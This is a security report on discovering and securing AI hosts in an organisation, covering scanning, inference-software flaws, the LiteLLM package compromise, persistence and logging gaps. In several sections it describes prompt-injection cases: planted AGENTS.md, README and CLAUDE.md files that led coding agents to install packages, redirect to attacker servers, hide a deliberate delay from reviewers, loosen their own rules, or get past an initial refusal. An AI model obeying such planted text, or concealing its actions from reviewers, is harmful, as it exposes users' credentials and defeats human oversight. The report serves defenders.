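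These numbers are probably too optimistic for a real laptop, because the one-third chance per scan applies only while the agent is working. If it works for a quarter of the day at random times, the chance falls to one in twelve, and eight scans find it only about half the time. Detection also depends on the provider. The intermittent agent used Anthropic's reserved addresses, where a connection is enough for a finding. With a provider on a shared network, the detector would also have to catch one of the agent's short-lived shells, which it did in only 4 of the 40 scans. At that rate, eight scans would find the agent about 57% of the time, even if the DNS entry were always present.

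The scans may also not be independent. In the main test, both the agent and the scans ran on regular schedules, so every run sampled nearly the same point in the agent's cycle. A difference of about a second in the start of the third scan decided whether the detector found the agent, and in all five runs with administrator rights the detector missed it. At a company, a script could easily run for five minutes on the hour while the scan always starts at half past, and repeating the scan would never find it. Scanning at random times would fix this, but it would not help find an agent inside WSL 2, which every scan misses for the same reason, regardless of timing.

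More frequent scans also create a more detailed record of when each employee works with an agent. Canale and Soulis advise European employers to assume that they need a data protection impact assessment, and they note that French companies with at least 50 employees must consult the works council before introducing such monitoring. When their program finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice that they have to acknowledge. This is fairer than searching in secret, and it may prompt the user to explain what the agent is for.

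### Scanning for Linux tool servers and inference machines

Agent Detector runs only on Windows, but shared tool servers and GPU nodes usually run Linux. Canale and Soulis expect Linux to have the same six layers, with weaker records of which programs have run, but they haven't built a Linux version. A team can start searching for these machines from the network.

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends that organisations regularly scan their networks for MCP servers that are unauthorised, out of date or open to anyone. It also suggests comparing each scan with the previous one, since a server's port can change.

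An ordinary port scan may show only that a machine runs some kind of web service. To identify the service, a scanner must exchange a few messages with it. *NSE submission* (Williams, 2026) offers scripts that do this for Nmap, a widely used network scanner. One opens an MCP connection and checks for a valid reply, while another recognises common programs for serving models, including vLLM, Ollama and Triton. A careless scan of a tool server could change data in the systems behind it. By default, the scripts never call an MCP tool and send a model at most one short greeting, which the user can turn off.

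Williams works for the security consultancy NCC Group and tested the scripts on real servers, but he submitted them in June 2026, five weeks before the current version of MCP came out. A team should therefore try the scripts on a known, up-to-date server before trusting a scan that finds nothing. TrustedSec, another consultancy, has added a search for local language models to its scanner, with separate sets of checks for internal and external networks.

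At the invented company, a scan from the right part of the network could find the 20 shared tool servers and the ten inference machines. It would miss most of the tool servers on the 300 laptops because those use stdio or listen only on the loopback address. It would also miss most agents, which usually make connections rather than accept them. Firewalls between departments can hide servers too, so the team may need a scanner in each part of the network. The scans need authorisation and a known source address because an intruder exploring the network would produce similar traffic.

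### Network, cloud and purchasing records

DNS logs from the company's name servers show which machines have looked up a model provider's domain. On a developer's laptop this may mean little, but on a database server or a build machine it is a good reason to look for an agent. Lookups of a model library such as Ollama's can also point to a future inference machine, because someone has to download the model before running it. Lookups of Hugging Face are a weaker clue because people also use the site for other things. DNS logs are much less useful for finding tool servers, which may never contact a model.

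Flow records can help find unlisted AI hosts. If 40 laptops suddenly start connecting to an unlisted machine, the team should find out what it offers, because an inference machine that serves many colleagues would produce a similar pattern. The pattern doesn't prove that the service involves AI, so flow records are best for choosing which machines to scan or inspect.

In the cloud, a team can ask the provider for a list of the organisation's virtual machines and pick out the types that have GPUs. Tool servers are harder to identify because they run on ordinary machine types. Some security products combine several lists. Microsoft, for example, shows agents from its own and other supported cloud platforms on the same page as the local agents that Defender finds. Neither kind of list will include an account that an employee opened with a personal credit card.

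Many companies run containers with Kubernetes, which assigns them to machines. Its central records include each container's software image, start command and requested resources. Searching these records for GPU requests will find most inference programs, along with training jobs. Searching the images and start commands can find tool servers that need no GPU. The team should save the results regularly or keep the audit log, because a container may be gone by the next search.

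Research groups often share GPU nodes through a scheduler such as Slurm, which records who ran a job, on which node, for how long and with how many GPUs. A job that runs for weeks might be a model server or a long training run, so someone has to ask its owner which it is. The scheduler doesn't record programs that users start by logging in to a node directly. The team can look for those by comparing the scheduler's records with actual GPU use and investigating any busy GPU that has no job assigned to it.

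Purchasing records work best for finding expensive hardware. A server with eight GPUs leaves an order and a delivery address, and the finance department may know about it before the security team does. A small model on a laptop the company already owns fits the description in Zentera's *Local LLM Security*, a vendor's product page, which says that local AI leaves only a running process, while hosted AI leaves a contract and an invoice. Purchasing records can lead to a machine's owner but can't show what it runs now.

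### How often to search

Lists of servers go out of date quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports four surveys of MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026, with 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappearing within three days between consecutive surveys. The paper attributes this to rapid deployment without security review, although a server can also seem to disappear when its owner closes it to outsiders. Internal servers may last longer, but a yearly search would still miss many of them.

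The CIS Controls, a widely used security checklist, give reasonable intervals for finding machines of any kind. Tenable's *CIS Critical Security Controls v8* lists a daily active scan and a weekly review of DHCP logs, which record each machine that receives a network address automatically. Safeguard 1.5 in the Controls Assessment Specification adds passive discovery, which finds machines by listening to network traffic, with an inventory update at least once a week. The team still has to work out which of these machines are AI hosts.

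Agents may also create new things to find. Canale and Soulis model the number of unapproved scripts, automations and tool servers in a company, *X*, from one month to the next:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)*X*ₜ + ρ*A*ₜ

Here δ is the share of items that the company removes or people abandon each month, φ is the share that can create further items without a person, and σ is how many each of those creates in a month. The last term is what *A* employees with agents add at a rate of ρ items each. If σφ is larger than δ, the total grows exponentially. Suppose a tenth of the items at the invented company are agents and each creates one new item a month, so σφ is 0.1. If the company removes 5% a month, the total grows by 5% a month before counting what employees add. If it removes 15%, the total levels off as long as the number of employees with agents is stable.

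Nobody has measured σ, as the paper acknowledges, and it could be close to zero at most companies, so the model can't be used to make forecasts. Its practical point is about δ, because a company can't deliberately remove a script or server it hasn't found.

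## How are AI hosts compromised, and how does an intruder keep access?

An intruder can get into an AI host by five main routes. Four are also familiar from web servers: an interface with no authentication, a flaw in the server software, a compromised package, and a credential left in a file. The fifth, prompt injection through an instruction file, works only if a language model follows text that the intruder wrote.

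| Route | Precondition | Access gained | First trace | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface without authentication | The intruder can reach the service over the network | Whatever the service can do | A request from an unfamiliar machine | Authentication, and a firewall rule for the machines that need the service |
| Flaw in inference software | The intruder can reach a vulnerable version | Control of the machine, or requests sent from it | The model server starts a shell or makes an unusual connection | An update, and limits on egress |
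| Compromised package | Someone, or an agent, installs the bad version | Everything the installing account can read | A connection to an unknown domain | Fixed versions, and a waiting period for new releases |
| Instruction file | An agent starts in a folder with the file and obeys it | The user's own permissions | A change to the agent's settings or an unexpected installation | Approval prompts, a sandbox and a review of the files |
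| Credential in a configuration file | The intruder can read the file | The account that the credential opens | A sign-in from an unfamiliar address | Short-lived credentials kept outside the file |

### Interfaces without authentication

An intruder can disrupt a model server without exploiting a software flaw if its administrative functions require no authentication. LMDeploy, an open-source program for serving models, had several such functions that required none by default, according to *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), an analysis by the cloud security company Sysdig. One of them disconnects machines that share the work of running a model, so anyone who could reach it and knew or guessed a machine's identifier could interrupt the service.

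An open tool server can be worse because it has standing access to other systems. At the invented company, an intruder on one laptop could query the orders database through a shared tool server without learning the database password. The database would log an ordinary query from the tool server's usual account. The first useful trace would be on the tool server, as a call from a laptop that had never used the tool before. Without authentication, though, the server can log the laptop's address but not who made the call.

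An internal AI service without authentication is like a database or administration page left open on an ordinary server. People who set up these services often assume that everyone on the network is a colleague, whereas operators of public web servers expect requests from strangers. A firewall helps, but it doesn't stop an intruder who controls a permitted laptop, so the service also needs authentication.

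### Flaws in inference software

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, which sells software for monitoring running applications, found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted messages over the network and unpacked them with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Unpacking a pickle can run code, and the port that received the messages required no authentication, so anyone who could reach the port could run commands on the machine.

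The researchers then found almost the same fault in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. They named the faults ShadowMQ because all the programs received the messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. The fault spread because the projects copied code from one another. SGLang's developers noted at the top of the vulnerable file that they had adapted it from vLLM.

Meta and Modular replaced pickle with safer formats. NVIDIA made its program check that each message came from a sender with a shared secret, and vLLM switched its default to a new engine without the fault. When The Hacker News (2025) covered the findings in November 2025, Oligo considered SGLang's fixes incomplete and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve still vulnerable. The Hacker News gives two severity scores for the original Llama flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. Critical flaws start at 9.0, so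 a team that hurries only for those would have rushed to patch this one only if it used the higher score.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet. It's unclear how many belong to vulnerable inference machines, because many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ and a port's ZeroMQ greeting doesn't show whether the program behind it uses pickle. On an internal network, the intruder would usually need to reach the ports that the machines in a cluster use to communicate. The model's API log may not record the attack because the message never passes through the API. Flow records could show a connection from outside the cluster, and an endpoint sensor, if installed, could show the model server starting a shell.

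Unsafe unpacking is an old fault, and Java web servers had a wave of similar flaws from 2015. The LMDeploy flaw, called server-side request forgery, also has a long history on web servers. Models that interpret images often accept a link to an image, which the server then downloads. LMDeploy did not check whether the link led to an internal address, so an intruder could use the model server to send requests to machines that were unreachable from outside.

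Sysdig ran a vulnerable copy on a honeypot, a decoy machine for attracting attackers, and recorded the first attack 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, first trying to get temporary credentials from the cloud's metadata service and then looking for databases and other services on the same machine. Nobody had published exploit code, so Sysdig concludes that the attacker worked from the advisory, which named the affected file and parameter.

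The 12.5-hour figure depends on the starting point. LMDeploy's maintainers had published the advisory in their repository on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig leaves that period out because repository advisories are hard to search, but an attacker who watched the project could have started then. The target was a decoy, so the attack shows how soon someone tried, but not whether any company lost data. If a server accepts requests from the internet, a monthly patching cycle is much too slow even for a three-and-a-half-day window. The invented company would have more time to patch its ten internal machines, because an attacker would first need a way into the network.

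The Hacker News (2026) lists stolen cloud credentials and access to internal services among the possible consequences. The main fixes are to install version 0.12.3 or later and to limit where the server can connect. On Amazon's cloud, a team can also allow only the newer version of the metadata service, which requires a session token that an attacker can't get with this kind of forged request.

An inference process may have good reasons to connect to the metadata service, to its own machine or to a private address. Sysdig reports that inference machines typically come with a Redis database for caching prompts, and models that run across several machines exchange data over private addresses. A model server may also need credentials from the metadata service, for example to download its weights from cloud storage. Sysdig recommends an alert for every such connection and says there should be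 none in normal operation, which is doubtful. A team would do better to record the normal connections first and raise an alert for new ones.

### Compromised packages

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. LiteLLM lets a program use models from many providers through one interface, and some companies run it as a gateway, so a machine with LiteLLM installed may hold keys for several providers. LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner in their build system (*Security Update*, 2026). Datadog Security Labs describes the LiteLLM attack as one step in a campaign that had already passed through Trivy, npm (the public library of JavaScript packages) and the security company Checkmarx.

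The malicious code collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a domain that resembled the project's own. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the code ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

That file also exposed the attack. FutureSearch, which first reported the package to PyPI, explains in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that an MCP plugin in the Cursor code editor had pulled the package in as an indirect dependency. The file started a second Python process, which read the file and started another, until the machine crashed. Without this mistake by the attackers, the first trace would probably have been a connection to an unfamiliar domain, which is easy to overlook on a developer's laptop.

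The maintainers say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The maintainers tell users to check anything installed until 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload, and a team searching its build logs should use that longest period. PyPI estimates about 1,700 installs a minute, of which 40% to 50% took the newest version. Over 2 hours and 32 minutes, that would be roughly 100,000 to 130,000 malicious installs, but automated builds install the same package repeatedly, so the number of machines was probably much lower.

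Warnings came too late to prevent most of these installs. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, alerted the oss-security mailing list the next day, after PyPI had removed both versions. Teams could still use the warning to find affected machines, but the secrets on them had probably already been stolen.

Compromised packages affect web servers too. Trend Micro argues that attackers are using the same supply-chain methods against AI software as they have used elsewhere for a decade, and LiteLLM fits that description. But AI hosts can receive new code more often. A web server usually gets new packages when someone deploys a release, while launchers such as npx and uvx can download a tool server when an agent starts it, and may install the newest version if the configuration doesn't name one. A developer can thus receive a malicious release by opening her editor.

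Naming a fixed version of the tool server prevents this only if the team also fixes the versions of the packages it depends on. LiteLLM's maintainers did both in their official container image, and they say its users were unaffected. PyPI also discusses "dependency cooldowns", which make a machine ignore new releases for a set period. A one-day cooldown would have avoided LiteLLM's malicious versions. But cooldowns also delay security fixes, so a team that uses one needs a way to let urgent updates through.

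Agents add another way for malicious packages to arrive, because they can choose packages themselves. Some websites publish llms.txt files to help agents navigate the site. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports on researchers who checked 6,214 domains and found 120 whose files pointed to unregistered packages or domains. The researchers registered harmless packages under some of these names and set them to report back when installed. A machine at a Fortune 500 company made contact in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. A person can also copy a wrong package name from a web page, but is more likely than an agent to notice that the package is a day old and has no users.

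### Instruction files

Coding agents look for instruction files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in the folder where they start. Developers use these files to explain how a project works and how to run its tests. In October 2026, Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, described a malicious AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious npm package, function-color, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Forever's software blocked the installation. Nobody knew how the file got there, but a website can save a file to Downloads without the user clicking anything.

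Forever's researchers then tested the attack. When they opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it first changed its own settings and then installed the package. They report that this worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most of those tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and they ran the real package only once, on an isolated virtual machine. Codex acts on the file only in trusted folders, which include Downloads once the user has worked there.

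The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, which was harder to fool. The file described a new address for the model as the company's internal gateway, and Claude Code switched to it about half the time. Its requests and the user's login token then went to the researchers' server. The two success rates are a poor basis for comparing the products because the files and their goals were different.

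How often people start agents in Downloads matters as much as these rates. About half of Forever's customers start them there at least sometimes, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. Forever sells agent monitoring, so its customers may use agents more than most organisations do.

Other researchers have successfully attacked agents through README files, the installation and usage guides included in nearly every software project. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests in which hidden instructions made agents send out sensitive data in up to 85% of cases. The AI Now Institute asked Claude Code and Codex, with several models including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to assess the security of a third-party library's code. According to The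 Hacker News (2026), the agent read in the README that the project had a security checker, decided that running it was part of the job, and ran the attacker's program without an approval prompt.

The nearest counterpart on a web server is .htaccess, a file that changes the Apache web server's settings for a single folder. An intruder who uploads one can change how the server treats everything in that folder. But Apache interprets the file by fixed rules, and an administrator can switch the feature off. An agent may obey an instruction on one attempt and refuse it on the next, so one failed attempt to fool it in testing is weak evidence that it is safe.

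Google Cloud separates files in a code repository that execute from files that instruct the agent, which helps in deciding what a patch can fix. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish report on research by the security company Check Point, describes a Claude Code settings file that ran a command as soon as the agent opened a project, and another file that could start a malicious tool server without a warning. These were ordinary flaws that could be exploited without manipulating the model, and Anthropic has fixed them. Those fixes don't stop the README attack, because the agent itself decides to run the program.

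An agent's developer can decide which settings the agent may change without asking, and Claude Code's normal request for approval is one such control. Forever's researchers therefore go too far when they say that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. Backslash Security tested a similar attack on Codex and found that the safety checks depended on the agent's mode. It recommends treating an instruction file like a Makefile, a file of build commands that developers already know to read before running.

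For now, defenders can keep agents out of Downloads, read unfamiliar instruction files before starting an agent, and leave approval prompts and sandboxes on. The earliest trace is the new file, but a Markdown file in Downloads is unlikely to raise an alert. A change to the agent's settings soon after a session starts is a better signal, especially if the session record shows the user asked for something unrelated.

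### Credentials in configuration files

Agents and tool servers need credentials, and people often paste them into configuration files. According to ETN, Check Point examined about 46,500 published software packages and found that 428 accidentally included a local Claude Code settings file. About one in 13 of those files, or roughly 33, contained working credentials for npm, GitHub or Hugging Face. That is less than 0.1% of all the packages, but a single npm credential can let an intruder publish a malicious version of someone else's package.

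An intruder can also read such files through a flaw in the agent's own software. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) covers another study by Forever, which tested the browsers that coding tools use to preview a project. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a single local file could read the rest of the disk once the developer clicked on it. The researchers collected SSH keys, npm tokens and .env files, which hold passwords and other settings, from the test machine. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October 2026.

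Microsoft declined the report because VS Code asks developers whether they trust a folder before they work in it. Gal Weizman of Forever replied that everyone clicks "Trust" because the tool is unusable otherwise. He is probably right about most developers, and a prompt that people always accept gives little protection. Microsoft can still say it warned the developer, but that may matter more for assigning blame than for protecting the keys.

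Web servers have had the same problem for years, since a misconfiguration can expose a .env file to anyone who requests it. But a web server usually runs under its own account and needs only one application's credentials, whereas a coding agent has all the permissions of the signed-in user, as NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* points out.

Endpoint sensors often don't record every file a program reads, so the first trace of a stolen credential may be its use somewhere else. Short-lived credentials limit the damage because they may expire before an intruder can use them. A separate secret store also helps, but an intruder who controls the agent can still request any secret the agent is allowed to retrieve.

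### Where persistence resides

MITRE ATLAS has names for several ways of keeping access through an agent. Where it has no name for a technique, the table below uses the one from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers.

| Location | MITRE name | Why it survives a restart | Record of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent configuration and tool-server registrations | Modify AI Agent Configuration; AI Agent Tool Poisoning | The agent reads its settings and starts its tools again | File changes, and new processes beneath the agent |
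| Agent memory and instruction files | AI Agent Context Poisoning | The agent adds the saved text to later prompts | Session record, file changes, version history |
| Redirected model address | Modify AI Agent Configuration | The address is in a settings file or variable | File changes, DNS and proxy logs |
| Scheduled jobs and services | Scheduled Task/Job; Create or Modify System Process (ATT&CK) | The operating system starts them | Endpoint sensor, system log |
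| Model files | Manipulate AI Model | The server loads the same file again | Comparison with a known good hash |
| Container images and caches | Implant Internal Image (ATT&CK), for images | Each new container or installation copies the bad files | Build log, image hash, package list |
| Valid credentials | Valid Accounts | The credential works from any machine | Sign-in and API logs of the service it opens |

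D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, links attack techniques to the files and other artifacts they involve, which helps defenders know where to look. It does not yet list any artifacts for MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* or *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* techniques.

#### Agent settings and tools

In the Codex attack in the Downloads folder, Codex registered a new tool server in the settings for the whole computer, and Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports that later sessions loaded it whichever folder the user opened. Deleting the instruction file would have left the tool server in place. More generally, according to MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, a change to a shared configuration can outlast one agent and affect every other agent that uses it.

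A person may approve the change without knowing it. In Adversa AI's *SymJack*, researchers showed developers a request to copy a video file into a documentation folder. Approving it registered a malicious tool server, which ran with the user's permissions the next time the agent started. An approval in the session record is therefore weak evidence that the user wanted the change. An endpoint sensor can provide better evidence of what happened by recording which file actually changed.

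Removing a malicious package may also leave its changes to the agent's settings in place. A post on Coder Legion, a developer blogging site, describes an npm worm that added start-up commands to a project's agent settings. Those commands remained after the package was deleted and the npm cache cleared, and they ran again at the next session. The post is a weak source for the worm's details, but it names several security companies that found the same files.

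An intruder who controls a shared tool server can affect every agent that connects to it without changing anything on the laptops. They can alter what a tool does or the description of it that the model reads. At the invented company, one such change on one of the 20 shared machines could affect all 300 laptops. The team could find a changed description by saving each server's list of tools every day and comparing it with the previous day's. If only the tool's code had changed, the list would look the same, and the evidence would be in the server's files and deployment log.

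#### Memory and instruction files

Some agents save notes, such as a user's preferences, for later sessions. If an intruder gets an instruction into those notes, the agent may follow it weeks later in a conversation about something else. MITRE calls this context poisoning, and uses the same term for text planted in a single conversation. That text normally affects only that conversation, but it may still be there if the user resumes the conversation after a restart.

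Whether rebuilding the laptop removes the memory depends on where it is stored. If it is a file on the laptop, the rebuild deletes it, and an endpoint sensor might have recorded the change. If the provider stores it with the user's account, it comes back when the user signs in again, and the company may need the provider's help to find out when it changed.

Instruction files can also spread. In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, security researchers built a malicious software library that wrote its own AGENTS.md while Codex was setting up a project. The file told the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program and to leave this out of its summary for reviewers. OpenAI replied that the attack didn't add much risk because a malicious library can already run code. That fairly describes how the intruder gets in, but the file can remain after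 someone removes the library. If a developer adds it to the shared repository, every colleague who copies the project gets it too.

The repository's history would at least show who added the file and when. It is also a better record than the agent's account of its work, since an instruction file can include directions to leave things out of that account.

Check Point describes how an intruder broke into nine Mexican government agencies with help from Claude Code, which at first refused. The intruder then put penetration-testing instructions in a CLAUDE.md file, and later sessions adopted them automatically. According to ETN, 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. The agent belonged to the intruder, so this wasn't persistence on a victim's machine, but a file planted on a victim's laptop would reach each new session in the same way.

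An attacker can also get an agent to weaken its own instructions. Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) summarises tests in which a bug report contained instructions for coding agents to write more permissive rules into AGENTS.md. The attack succeeded 84.7% of the time. A company that keeps its safety rules in that file should make it read-only for the agent, or at least raise an alert when the agent edits it.

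#### Redirected model addresses

Forever's researchers redirected Claude Code to their own server, which let them copy the conversation and pose as the model, answering with commands for the agent to run. The redirect took effect the next time the user started Claude Code in the affected folder, and in about a fifth of tests the researchers could run code within the original session. MITRE's *AI Agent* describes this use of an agent already on the victim's machine as command and control, which is how an intruder sends instructions to a compromised computer.

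Companies redirect agents for good reasons, as the invented company does, so finding the setting proves little, and the team has to compare the address with the approved one. DNS logs could also show a laptop looking up an unfamiliar domain whenever the agent starts. The company's own inference machine or gateway would stop receiving that agent's requests, which is worth investigating if the agent's process is still busy on the laptop.

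#### Services, models and images

The LiteLLM malware installed a conventional backdoor on Linux, a background service that ran under the user's account and so needed no administrator rights. The service was named sysmon, like Microsoft's logging tool, so a hurried analyst might think it was legitimate. If the malware found a Kubernetes credential, it also tried to start a highly privileged container on every machine in the cluster and install the backdoor on each machine's disk, where it would remain after the containers were deleted. FutureSearch advises checking for the service and for unexpected containers in Kubernetes. Both traces would be the same on a cluster of web servers.

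None of these cases involved a model file, but one would be a good hiding place on an inference machine. Some older model formats use pickle, so an intruder who replaced such a file could run code each time the server loaded it. A newer format, safetensors, stores only numbers and a description of them. An intruder could still alter the numbers to make the model behave differently on certain inputs, and a malware scanner wouldn't detect the change. Comparing the file's hash with one recorded when the file was known to be good would reveal either kind of tampering.

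Restarting a container normally discards an intruder's changes, but if the image itself contains the malicious files, each restart brings them back. LiteLLM warned anyone who had built an image on 24 March without pinning the package to a specific version. Reinstalling the software can also restore the bad version from a package cache on the machine's own disk, in which case network logs would show no download.

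#### Valid credentials

An intruder with a working credential may not need to leave anything on the machine. Forever replayed a captured login token against Anthropic's service, which accepted the sender as the victim. Restoring the model's original address would have stopped new tokens from leaking, but the captured token would still have worked.

The laptop's logs would not record this use, because the requests would come from the intruder's computer. It would appear in the service's records of sign-ins and API calls, for instance as a new address or activity while the user was asleep. Many AI hosts also hold credentials that several agents share, which makes unusual activity harder to spot. Sharing also gives teams a reason to put off changing a credential, since every agent that uses it will stop working until someone gives that agent the new one. At the invented company, the intruder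 could still read the orders database after the security team replaced the developer's laptop, if nobody had changed the password stored in her tool server's configuration.

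## How do the logs of AI hosts compare with those of an ordinary server?

By default, AI hosts keep poorer records of who made each request than a well-run web server does, and an intruder can often change those records more easily. One advantage of agent hosts is that their session records contain both the user's request and the agent's actions, so an analyst can check whether the actions fit the request. Web servers rarely keep a comparable record.

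### A well-run web server

On a well-run Linux web server, the system log records who logged in and who used administrator rights. An audit service or endpoint sensor records new processes, a file-integrity tool reports changes to programs and settings, and flow records list network connections. The web server program adds a line to its access log for each request, typically with the caller's address, the time, the path, a status code and the size of the reply.

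A forwarding program copies all these logs to the SIEM within seconds or minutes, and the SIEM keeps them for a fixed period. For example, PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires companies that handle payment cards to keep audit logs for at least 12 months and have the latest three months ready to search.

Even this server's access log normally omits the contents of submitted forms, and it records the user's name only if the application supplies it. Many real web servers fall short of this description, so the comparison below is with good practice rather than average practice.

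The table assumes default settings on the AI hosts and no gateway.

| | Well-run web server | Agent host | Tool server | Inference machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the request? | Caller's address, and the user if the application logs it | The laptop's user account, which the person and the agent share | Often only the agent's address or a shared credential | Usually the caller's address |
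| What did they ask for? | The path, but rarely the contents of a form | The full prompt, in the session record | The tool's name and arguments, if the developer logs them | Usually only the path, which is the same for most prompts |
| What ran? | Processes, from the audit service or sensor | Tool calls in the session record, processes in the sensor | The function, if the developer logs it | The model; any tool call runs elsewhere |
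| What left the machine? | Size of each reply, plus flow records | Connections from the sensor, some content from the session record | Flow records, and perhaps the result of the call | Flow records, but not the model's answer |
| Where is the record? | In the SIEM, with a local copy | In files under the user's account | In the program's output or a file the developer chose | In the system journal, the container's output or a user's folder |
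| Who can alter it? | An administrator can alter the local copy, but few people can alter the SIEM's | The user, the agent and anyone who controls either | Often the account that runs the server | An administrator, or the user if the model runs on a laptop |

### Inference machines

An inference machine's access log can look like a web server's but contain much less information. By default, vLLM writes an access log but does not log request details or the model's answers. A path such as /orders/1182 in a web server's log shows which page someone opened, but an agent sends nearly all its prompts to the same vLLM path. The line for a ticket summary therefore looks like the line for a prompt that contains half the orders database.

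In vLLM, an operator can turn on request logging, which adds a request ID and the model's settings to the log. The prompt appears only at the debug level. An older version logged requests by default and a later version stopped doing so, so a team could have lost these records in an upgrade without any error message.

Some operators log even less. Red Hat's *vLLM arguments reference* suggests turning off the access log in production to reduce latency. If vLLM's other settings are left at their defaults, that would leave no record of individual requests. The time saved is probably small compared with the time a large model takes to answer, so a team should measure it before turning off the log.

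Logging every prompt produces large logs because agents such as Codex resend the conversation with each request, so the same text is logged many times. Suppose a session has 100 requests and each adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. The final conversation has 100,000 tokens, but the log would have 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million. vLLM can limit how much of each prompt it logs, but it keeps the beginning, where an agent puts the same general instructions every time. A short limit could therefore cut off the developer's question.

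The access log also gives little information about who made a request. vLLM can require an API key, but the log doesn't show which key the caller used, and the key protects only some functions. According to vLLM, anyone without a key who can reach the server may still be able to run the model through other paths, pause it or update its weights. The path alone is useful for detecting misuse of these control functions, because a developer's laptop should have no reason to request a change of weights. The optional gRPC interface has no authentication and uses a separate port, so the team shouldn't rely on the HTTP access log to cover it.

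vLLM's developers recommend putting a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests on behalf of another, in front of the program to add authentication and logging. vLLM's own log may then show the proxy's address for every request, so an analyst needs the proxy's log to identify the caller.

mistralrs, a smaller program for serving models, logs a request ID, the model, the status and the duration by default. That is more informative than vLLM's access log, but the listed fields include neither the prompt nor the caller's address. NVIDIA's Triton normally logs individual requests only after an operator raises its log level. NVIDIA also describes a way to carry a request ID through all the logs and traces of Dynamo, its newer software for running models across many machines. This makes it much easier to follow one request from machine to machine.

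Where Ollama writes its log depends on the operating system and how someone started it. According to Ollama's *Troubleshooting*, the log goes to the system journal on most Linux servers, to a file in the user's own folder on a Mac or Windows laptop, and to the container's output when Ollama runs in one. If someone starts Ollama by hand in a terminal, the log appears only there and may be lost when the window closes. A rule that forwards logs from one of these places will not collect them from the others.

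The company Ollama also tells users that it doesn't see their prompts when they run models locally, but prompts may still end up in the log on the machine. A security team can check by sending a recognisable test prompt and searching the log for it.

Containers cause a similar problem for other AI software. GitLab's *Enable logging for self-hosted models* explains that the company's gateway sends its logs to the program's output unless the operator names a file. Docker deletes a container's output along with the container, so a routine update can erase logs that haven't been forwarded. Web servers in containers have the same weakness, but companies have had longer to set up forwarding for them.

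### Tool servers

MCP leaves most logging decisions to the people who write agents and tool servers. The 2025 versions of the specification advise logging agents' tool use for audits but don't define which fields to record. They also let a tool server send log messages to the agent. Those messages help developers find faults, but they reach the security team only if the agent passes them on.

A team therefore can't assume that two tool servers keep the same records. The system behind the tool may have better records than the tool server. For example, if the invented company's database administrator has turned on query logging, the orders database will have the full text of each query.

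Tool descriptions are harder to recover after an attack. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems, points out that the model chooses tools by reading free-text descriptions that most monitoring systems can't see. A log of tool names would therefore show an ordinary call even after an intruder had changed a description. Saving a daily copy of each server's tool list would help, but logging a hash of the description with each call would show which version the server was offering at that moment.

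Shen and colleagues add that network tools meant to stop data leaks often don't inspect the contents of MCP messages. They can also miss data leaving a web server, but an agent can collect data from several systems in one session and pass it to a tool that legitimately sends external messages.

### Session files and telemetry

The session files on an agent host are the most detailed of these records, but coding agents keep them mainly so that users can resume their work. Each agent has its own format, which can change with a new version. Uber's collector needs a separate parser for each agent it supports, so a format change could leave it with incomplete sessions until someone updates the parser.

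The user or vendor also decides how long to keep the files, unless the company copies them. Claude Code, for example, deletes session files after 30 days by default. A company that discovers an intrusion six weeks after it happened would find only the last 30 days of sessions on the laptop. Li and colleagues report that Uber keeps its central copy for 13 months, slightly longer than PCI DSS requires for audit logs.

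Claude Code and Codex can also send telemetry, a stream of events about their own work, to a server the company chooses. The company has to turn this on, and neither product includes the text of prompts unless the company enables that too. The events reach the central system within seconds. Without the prompts, they can show that the agent called a tool but not what the user wanted.

Many programs export telemetry with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. An OpenTelemetry *trace* follows one request through several programs, and each step is a *span*. The project's conventions for generative AI standardize the names of fields such as the model, the number of tokens and the tool, so one SIEM rule could cover agents from several vendors. In 2025 the project still marked these conventions as in development, so the names could change and break such a rule. The conventions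 also make it optional to record the text of prompts and answers.

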